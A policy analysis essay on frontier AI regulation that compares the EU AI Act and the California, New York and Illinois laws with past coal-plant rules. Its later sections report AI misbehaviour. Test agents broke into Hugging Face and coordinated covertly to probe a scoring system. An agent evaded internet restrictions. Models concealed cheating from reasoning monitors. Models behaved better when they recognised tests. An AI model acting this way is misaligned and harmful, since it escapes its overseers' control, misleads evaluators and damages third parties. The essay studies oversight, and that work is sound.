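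Congress changed the law in 1977 to require new plants to remove a percentage of the sulphur dioxide that their coal would otherwise release. EPA's 1979 rule set this at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the coal, and kept the 1.2-pound limit. In practice, nearly every new coal plant needed a scrubber.

A plant might have had a choice between western coal, which would release 1 pound of sulphur dioxide per million units of heat, and local coal, which would release 6 pounds. Under the 1971 rule, the western coal complied without any equipment. Under the 1979 rule, the plant had to scrub the western coal's emissions down to 0.3 pounds, while local coal scrubbed by 90 percent would release 0.6 pounds. The western coal was still cleaner, but the owner now had to pay for a scrubber either way, and so had much less reason to pay for a long rail journey from the West.

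In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argue that high-sulphur coal producers and the miners' union joined environmental groups to secure this result. They estimated that it would cost billions of dollars more than necessary, and warned that it might make the air dirtier in some places because utilities would keep old, unscrubbed plants running longer rather than build expensive new ones.

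The case fits Stigler's theory quite well. Coal producers used the government to weaken a rival product, although the regulated firms were the power companies, many of which opposed the rule. The case also shows the difficulty with using statutes to define the public interest. Judged by the statute, EPA would appear to have obeyed Congress, since the law required a percentage reduction. If there was capture, most of it happened before EPA began to write the rule.

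Environmental groups later accused coal interests of pressing EPA to keep the 1.2-pound ceiling instead of adopting a lower one. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), a federal appeals court described meetings between EPA officials, the coal industry and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a major coal state. The court upheld the rule because the evidence in EPA's record supported it. That was a sensible legal test, but it can't settle whether EPA was captured, since an agency can yield to pressure and still choose a limit it can defend.

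Ackerman and Hassler give good evidence that coal producers wanted and worked for the percentage requirement, but it is harder to show that the producers were decisive. Environmental groups wanted scrubbers for their own reasons, including cleaner air in the West, and many legislators openly wanted to protect mining jobs. Whether protecting those jobs was in the public interest is partly a question of values, which evidence about lobbying cannot answer. Congress removed the percentage requirement in 1990 and introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide. Many utilities then cut their emissions by switching to low-sulphur coal.

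## Who chooses the safety methods under current AI laws

The main laws on the most capable AI models leave safety methods to the companies that train them, known as frontier developers. None goes as far as the rule that coal producers helped to win, which in practice required power companies to buy particular equipment. The AI laws mostly require each company to write down what it will do, in a document usually called a safety framework. In it, the company states which dangers it tests for, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and how it will respond if a test finds one.

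The laws differ more in who judges a developer's method, whether a government can overrule it, and when the developer's duties begin.

| Regime | Kind of rule | Who picks the method | Who judges whether it is adequate | Can the government order a measure or stop a model? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General duty, with a management-based code | Developer | Developer, then the European Commission | Yes, once the model is on the EU market | Models on the EU market; earlier stages are disputed |
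| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Management-based rule with disclosure | Developer | Developer | No | Development, internal use and release |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Management-based rule with disclosure | Developer | Developer | No, though developers must file a form | Development, internal use and release |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027, with audits from 2028) | Management-based rule with an audit | Developer | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | No, though developers must file a form | Development, internal use and release |
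| White House accord (September 2026) | Voluntary promise | Developer | Developer, with an outside auditor | No | Companies' internal controls |
| UK and US testing institutes | None | Developer | Developer, with the institutes' advice | No | Models that developers agree to share |

The laws in the table mainly regulate how companies plan, as EPA's rule on risk management plans does for chemical plants. None of them sets a performance standard. Such a standard might cap the yearly chance that a model contributes to a mass killing and let developers choose how to meet the cap.

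### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the definition, which covers risks that come from a model's most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security on a large scale. The act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times as high, at 10^26.

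Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to assess and mitigate is a general duty, because it specifies neither a method nor an acceptable level of risk. The developer must also evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. This requirement comes closest to naming a method, but much like OSHA's instruction to try ventilation before masks, it names only a type of measure, and the developer still designs the tests.

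Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for a code of practice to fill in the details. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A company that signs must write a safety framework, set its own criteria for acceptable risk, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it finds that the risks meet those criteria, so the company makes the first judgment about its own safety. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

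Article 56 of the EU AI Act would have let the European Commission write common rules itself if the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice had been late or inadequate. The Commission found the Code adequate in August 2025, so developers kept their freedom to choose their safety methods.

The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93* gives for the power to request measures. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and information under the European Commission's *Article 91*. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can get access to the source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a developer to mitigate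 a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Although these are formally requests, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear how specific such a request can be. On a narrow reading, the Commission can tell a developer to reduce a risk but must let the developer choose how, because Article 93 refers only to "mitigation measures". On a wider reading, it can name the measure, for example by telling the developer to switch off a model's ability to run code. Lawfare takes roughly the wider view, which seems stronger because Article 93 has no equivalent of the clause that stopped Homeland Security from requiring any particular measure at chemical plants, and an authority that can withdraw a model can presumably ask for less. But a request must be "necessary and appropriate",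 so a developer could still argue that a different safeguard would work equally well.

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission make developers comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mostly with documentation and legal representatives, but oddly doesn't mention Article 55 in that power. To order safety measures, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It could instead fine the developer for breaking Article 55, or restrict the model, since Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a restriction. A court might well require one anyway, because it would be strange to demand the least evidence for the harshest measure.

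A developer can avoid an order under Article 93 by offering commitments during talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. The developer still picks the method, much as an oil company does in a safety case, but the method has to satisfy a regulator.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, and all three use what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the same core template. The main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

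California's SB 53 came first. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These include the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies, its use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

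The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard for that approach. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in three out of ten tests. Even if a biologist thought one in ten was already too many, California's attorney general probably could not sue over the choice of three, because the law requires the developer to define a threshold but does not specify what it should be. The attorney general could sue if the model reached three and the company did not add the safeguards.

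Under a slightly stricter reading, a document with an absurd threshold might not count as a framework at all, because the law defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and requires courts to interpret its provisions liberally. This argument could work against a company that wrote ten meaningless paragraphs, but is unlikely to help with a real disagreement between experts.

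New York's RAISE Act is similar but a little more demanding. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, and it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services with power to write rules to implement the act.

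The scope of that power is uncertain. The act allows the office to consider extra requirements for reporting and publication, which suggests that its rules should concern information. But the office may also adopt any rules "needed" to implement the act, and these might include minimum standards for what a detailed description contains. On either reading, the office would struggle to justify requiring a specific safety method, because the act leaves that choice to the developer.

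New York's legislature passed a much stronger bill in June 2025. It prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under this general duty, a court would have decided in a dispute whether the risk was unreasonable, whatever the company's own framework allowed. A 2026 amendment replaced that text with a version that has no such ban (New York State Senate, 2026). It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

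A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contact people. The requirement resembles a licence, but the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers. Illinois has a very similar requirement.

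California's penalties for more serious violations are also small by European standards. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove 600 violations to reach the same amount.

#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but its requirements for developers to have a framework and undergo annual independent audits start in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law's maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

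The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must have access to the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. The audit therefore checks whether the company did what it promised, which the California and New York laws don't require any outsider to do. The auditor does not have to decide whether the promises were good enough, although it may notice weaknesses while assessing the internal controls.

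To keep auditors independent, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient. New Zealand's private building certifiers had a similar incentive, because builders could take their business elsewhere.

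The state may not see everything the auditor finds. The act gives officials access to the audit report "with redactions", which suggests that the developer can hide trade secrets and security details even from them. Another provision exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from public records requests, so the legislature must have expected officials to hold some. The first provision is more specific and probably prevails, in which case officials would see the full report only if the developer handed it over voluntarily.

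Two California bills from 2025 would have given outsiders a larger role in judging AI developers' safety methods. Under SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify developers against safety standards, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. Neither bill had become law by the start of 2026.

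### Federal policy and voluntary testing

Federal law could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, and Illinois went ahead with its law about seven months later. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. All three states also let developers meet some or all of their duties by complying with an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved as a substitute. In Illinois, the federal rule would have to include independent audits.

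So far, federal policy has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Regulators could not penalise a company just for leaving the accord, though they might be able to act against one that deceived customers or investors by falsely claiming in public to follow it. On 30 September, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), but the commission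 doesn't enforce any of the laws in the table.

The UK and US governments also test models without regulating them. The UK set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, now the AI Security Institute, but did not regulate how companies develop frontier models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The government elected in 2024 promised to do so, but its *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The American equivalent is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both bodies test some models before release, with the developers' agreement.

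These tests can be useful because government scientists may know more than a company about weapons or cyberattacks. But neither institute grants licences. If a test reveals a problem, the institute can advise the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, and the developer can decline. The European AI Office has more power because it can demand access to a model on the EU market and require the developer to respond to its findings.

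### When the law enforces a company's own promises

Before these laws, a developer that broke its own framework mostly risked its reputation. Now a large developer in California can face a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and New York will have the same rule from 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also includes it, in the version that first passed the state senate. Such a rule gives a company's promise legal force even if officials don't know enough about AI to say what the company should have promised.

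The drawback is that a company can break a promise only if the promise is fairly definite. Suppose one developer writes that it will not use a new model internally until outside experts have tested it for two weeks, and another writes that it will seek outside testing "as appropriate". If both give their staff an untested model, only the first has clearly violated its framework, so its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording next time.

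Published frameworks already leave companies plenty of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the non-profit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

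Stelling and colleagues measured whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so these scores don't show that the companies are unsafe. A company might have strong safeguards that it has never published. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. It may also be unfair to expect a young industry to match one with decades of experience.

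But inexperience doesn't explain all of the low scores. A company that combined the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would score 54 percent, three times the median. On governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, a long-standing practice in other industries that doesn't depend on new science.

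Meta's policy shows how much wording can matter. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, Meta would develop or deploy a model that contributes substantially to a threat "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". This condition is fairly clear and covers development as well as release. But Meta also plans to "confirm internally" that its safeguards are sufficient. If it sincerely but wrongly concluded that they were, an attorney general would find it hard to prove a violation.

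#### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that many developers' policies set out when they would halt development or deployment because their safeguards were insufficient. In one of the best-known examples, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

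In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge from the policy. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. If only one company stops, the others will still build the most dangerous models, perhaps with less care. Reports about risk may also do more good than a pledge that nobody expects the company to keep. However, a condition about competitors makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is also when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another, they could weaken their standards together.

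SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped the pledge, and it allowed the change. A large developer can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general has no power to reject a weak justification or restore the old pledge. Anthropic could have faced a penalty if it had kept the pledge and later broken it, but it faced none for dropping the pledge first. Competition is enough to explain the rewrite, though, and a $1 million penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size, so the law need not have caused it.

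The 30-day period also makes it unclear which version of its framework a developer must follow before it publishes a change. Suppose a developer changes its framework on 1 June, drops a test the same day, and publishes the new version on 25 June. It may have complied throughout, because the law defines a framework as the company's documented protocols and allows 30 days to publish a change. Or it may have violated the law for more than three weeks, because it had to follow the version on its website. The second reading protects the public better, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance supports it, but the definition supports the first, and a court could adopt either.

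In California, a developer that removes a promise from its framework no longer has a duty to keep that promise. European law limits such changes more, at least as written. A developer that weakens its framework still has to mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and the Commission can decide that the new framework isn't enough.

Frameworks can also leave out who is supposed to act. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, used developers' published policies and the law to reconstruct how a typical company controls the AI agents that write its software. They could not find a named person or body responsible for pausing or restricting an agent, reporting incidents, or assessing catastrophic risk. The policies did identify someone who could temporarily expand an agent's use before an audit, but no one with equivalent power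 to reduce it. Companies may have assigned these roles internally, and an Illinois auditor could find out because the audit must cover whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running programs. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

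METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

OpenAI later voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks. No US regulator could have ordered the pause under the laws in the table. Ordinary laws on hacking and negligence still apply, though a prosecutor would have difficulty showing criminal intent if no person had meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

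The incident happened during a company's own test, without any customer involved, so it shows where each law begins.

| Law | Training | Testing before release | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Disputed | Disputed | Probably not, if purely internal | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Framework applies once the model passes 10^26 operations, and arguably earlier | Framework, and reports of some incidents | Framework, incident reports and regular risk summaries | All of these, plus a public report on the model |
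| New York and Illinois | As in California, with a filing before development | As in California | As in California | As in California |

Only California's law was fully in force. New York's had not yet taken effect, and the governor of Illinois had signed his state's law four days before the attack began. The EU's duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August.

#### Was it a critical safety incident in California?

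California requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is the theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that leads to death or injury. Another is a loss of control that causes death or injury. A break-in at a software company is unlikely to meet either definition.

The third kind is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This is better read as covering only catastrophic harm, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The law lists a cyberattack without human oversight among the dangers, so someone could argue that even a small attack of this kind counts. But then almost any unsupervised hack would qualify, and the legislature would have had little reason to set such high thresholds.

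The last kind fits best. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. But it excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that it designed the test to elicit hacking and that the agents hacked. The counterargument, which follows the law's wording more closely, is that "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not secret coordination outside the agents' limits. Even so, the attorney general would have to show that the agents used deception and that an attack on a scoring system revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

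If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days after discovering it to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. The law keeps these reports out of public records, and the office's first summary is not due until 2027, so residents would not learn from the state whether a company had reported a particular attack.

The company's own framework may be a better basis for enforcement. SB 53 requires the framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model evading oversight. If OpenAI had promised to isolate its agents during tests and had not done so properly, it could have violated the law even if the attack was not a reportable incident. The case would be much weaker if OpenAI had promised only "appropriate" precautions.

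The law does not define "internal use", so it is also unclear whether a test counts. The phrase could cover only ordinary work, such as writing the company's software, or any running of a model inside the company. The meaning affects the risk summaries that large developers must send to the state, usually every three months. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment might have nothing to send. But the company's framework must explain how it assesses those risks, so a company that never assessed them would probably be breaking its own rules.

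The law defines a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a new model might fall outside the definition until its training passes that number. But the law also covers companies that have only started to train such a model, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from development. This uncertainty matters less for later stages of training, because operations used to train an earlier version of the model count towards the total.

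#### Does the EU act cover unreleased models?

If OpenAI's agents were running on a model the company had already released in Europe, the AI Act very probably covered the risk, because Article 55 applies to systemic risks from a model's "development" and "use" as well as its release. If the model was unreleased, the text can be read as covering the risk or as excluding it.

On the narrow reading, the act didn't apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A recital (a non-binding introductory passage that explains the law) also exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes. The Article 2(8) exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that means a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not meant its agents to reach a real company.

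On the wider reading, the duties begin before a model's release. Article 55 mentions risks from development, which would make little sense if developers could ignore them until release. Companies must also notify the Commission when they know that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, which may be before training ends. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's life and to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

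The wider reading is more convincing for a model that a developer plans to offer to European customers, since making it safe by the day of release requires work beforehand, while the narrow reading is stronger for a model that a company never intends to sell. In both cases, the power to withdraw a model from the market doesn't help while the model is still inside the company.

This gap may be growing more important. According to IAPS, a think tank, frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. Its *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that outsiders can see little of this use and that regular risk reports may be one of the few ways to manage the danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that the risks begin during development, while outside evaluators often test only the finished product.

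A federal bill, *The Frontier Act*, would deal with part of the problem. The July 2026 draft from Rep. Trahan's office also lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, but doesn't require a death or injury. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside that definition. It might still have said that it never lost control, because it could shut the agents down once it found them. Carlucci and colleagues note that some researchers reserve "loss of control" for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from what a system is supposed to do.

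## Whether the reasons for deference hold for AI developers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) describes almost all Western AI regulation so far as management-based, whether governments impose it or companies volunteer for it. The usual argument for leaving AI developers to choose their own safety methods has five premises:

1. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
2. Safety methods change faster than rules.
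3. Nobody has proven that one method is safer than the others.
4. Outsiders can check the result.
5. The regulator can act if the check fails.

If the premises about knowledge, speed and proof are true, a regulator who required a specific method would probably choose the wrong one. Even so, the public may not be safe when developers choose the method, because that depends on whether anyone can check the result and act on it.

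### Developers know more than regulators

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make a careful case for deference. They want the law to begin with broad principles, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and to become more specific as good practice emerges. Frontier developers employ many of the leading safety researchers, can give them unrestricted access to the models, and pay much higher salaries than other research institutions.

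This is convincing for training methods, but developers know less about their products than a refinery's engineers do. An engineer can look up which steel a pipe should contain, but AI developers do not specify most of a model's behaviour in advance and often learn what it can do only by testing it. Hugging Face had already disclosed an attack on its systems when OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Governments may also know more about some dangers. Schuett and colleagues point out that national security experts have experience with hostile states, which many companies lack, and that experts have already written fairly specific guidelines on protecting AI systems from theft.

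Knowing more also doesn't give a company a reason to use its knowledge for the public's benefit. Schuett and colleagues expect market pressure to make developers invest too little in safety. They are unsure whether this favours detailed rules or principles, since companies may abuse the discretion that principles give them but may also game detailed rules. Their solution relies on regulators judging methods they could not have designed. Finding a flaw in a plan is usually easier than writing the plan, but the regulator still needs staff who understand it. Schuett and colleagues therefore want governments to build up expertise urgently, gain powers to investigate, and perhaps station officials permanently in developers' offices.

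The American state laws give developers the freedom this proposal recommends, but very little of the supervision. Someone could therefore fully accept the argument for principles and still think those laws inadequate.

### Methods change faster than rules

CPSC took 22 years to abandon its table-saw rule, whereas an AI method might be obsolete in two years. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, add that AI has too many uses for fixed rules to cover. For example, if a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by postcode, and the ban could stop its developer from finding and correcting the problem. Coglianese and Crum prefer to make companies continually look for and manage such risks.

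However, most of this variety is in how people use AI, from chatbots to cancer screening to delivery robots. The computing clusters in which a handful of companies train frontier models are much more alike. A rule against connecting hacking tests to the live internet would make sense for almost any model. Coglianese and Crum themselves leave room for targeted rules, and suggest, for example, that a regulator might require chatbots to direct people who ask about self-harm methods to a crisis line.

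Rapid change also makes deference riskier. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who visits once a year may study safeguards for a model the company has already replaced. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, some companies will write their risk plans only as a formality.

A legislature can reduce the danger of outdated rules by letting an agency revise them quickly, or by making each rule expire after two years unless the agency renews it. The speed at which AI changes is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to have no specific requirements at all.

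### No method is proven safer

Three candidates differ greatly in how far developers already use them and how good the evidence for them is.

#### Hiding a model's reasoning from its graders

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The safer practice is to give the grader only the answer and actions, and keep the reasoning for people and monitoring software to read.

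The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model watch for cheating by a second model on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the second model's reasoning, but 60 percent when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the second model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, it continued to cheat but stopped revealing its intentions there.

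This is good evidence that grading the reasoning can destroy its value as a warning, but even ungraded reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

OpenAI has said since 2024 that it avoids training its models' reasoning to look acceptable, and in 2025 researchers from several rival companies urged developers to consider how their decisions affect the readability of such reasoning. The practice costs little money, and its main drawback is that the developer gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better and may have to keep the raw text from customers. Developers can also break the practice by accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let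 graders see the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview.

#### Isolating agents from live systems

The case for isolation, like the case for bleach, is mainly a prediction from how the method works, since an agent with no connection to the outside world can't break into another company's computers. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted version of this setup, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). By November it had concluded that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company cuts whole clusters off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try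 to get out.

These attempts matter because isolation can be incomplete. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI now also monitors its agents and accepts that it should not rely on isolation alone.

In Help Net Security, OpenAI said little about the total cost but reported substantial engineering work and significant delays to research. It estimated that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. For a company that spent $1 billion on that computing, the extra cost would be $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. A careful developer could therefore be at a large competitive disadvantage to a careless one unless a rule applied to both.

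Isolation doesn't help once customers use an agent that needs the internet to do its work. But for hacking tests and frontier training, isolation is about as well proven as bleach was for sewage works. A regulator could forbid live internet connections during these tests and training runs and still let developers choose the software that enforces the ban.

#### Building less autonomous systems

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain its observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would state how uncertain they were. This design comes closest to inherently safer technology because it would remove the hazard of a system acting towards its own goals.

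Bengio and colleagues also suggest using such a system to estimate the risk of harm from another AI agent's next action and block the action if the risk is too high, which would make the system an active safeguard rather than an inherent one.

The evidence for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical, and no major developer has replaced its agents with such a system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to work on the idea. The cost to developers could be enormous, because customers want agents that finish whole tasks. A user could also ask a question-answering system what to do next, carry out the answer and ask again, which would restore much of an agent's autonomy. An order to adopt Scientist AI now would be technology-forcing, because no working example exists at full scale.

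Developers can already use a milder version, in which a person must approve certain actions before an agent takes them. Carlucci and colleagues assume that a typical company's controls include approval for commands outside a permitted list. Waiting for approval slows the agent down, and people who approve hundreds of harmless commands may stop reading them carefully.

The premise that no method is proven is therefore right about Scientist AI, partly right about hidden reasoning, and mostly wrong about isolation.

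### Outsiders can check the result

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR got the lowest figure when it gave the model the least credit for those attempts.

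Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them would depend entirely on how the evaluator scored cheating. A strict evaluator could reasonably say that cheating doesn't prove the model can do the task. But finding unexpected ways around the rules may make a model more dangerous, so a low score under strict scoring wouldn't necessarily mean the model was safer.

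Models can also recognise tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained two models to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking rules. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But after the training, the models mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers also found evidence that recognising a test reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

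Tests could greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, an evaluator will measure a rate of 1 percent. If a new version recognises 99 percent of tests, the measured rate will fall to 0.1 percent, although the model is as dangerous as before.

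An AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone at the company intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the emissions test. Measuring emissions under real conditions exposed Volkswagen, and AI developers can allow a similar check by keeping records of what their models do and letting outsiders sample them. But this catches misconduct only after it has happened, and the outsiders would need access to records that may contain customers' private information.

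Developers can't easily calculate the risk either. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the risk of losing control over AI step by step, as oil companies do for fires, and found that every stage failed. Researchers have no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate how often one might occur, and no mature tests of how a model tends to behave.

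Results are easier to check for some AI systems than for others. Coglianese and Crum think an AI braking system in a car should pass the same test as any other brakes. For general-purpose models, though, an inspector may find it much easier to check a method than a result. An inspector can find out whether a training cluster has an internet connection, but nobody can yet measure the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. Under the framework that Coglianese and Lazer proposed in 2003, a technology mandate suits an industry whose firms are alike, and performance standards suit results that a regulator can measure. By those criteria, training clusters are a better candidate for a mandate than for a performance standard.

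### The regulator can act if the check fails

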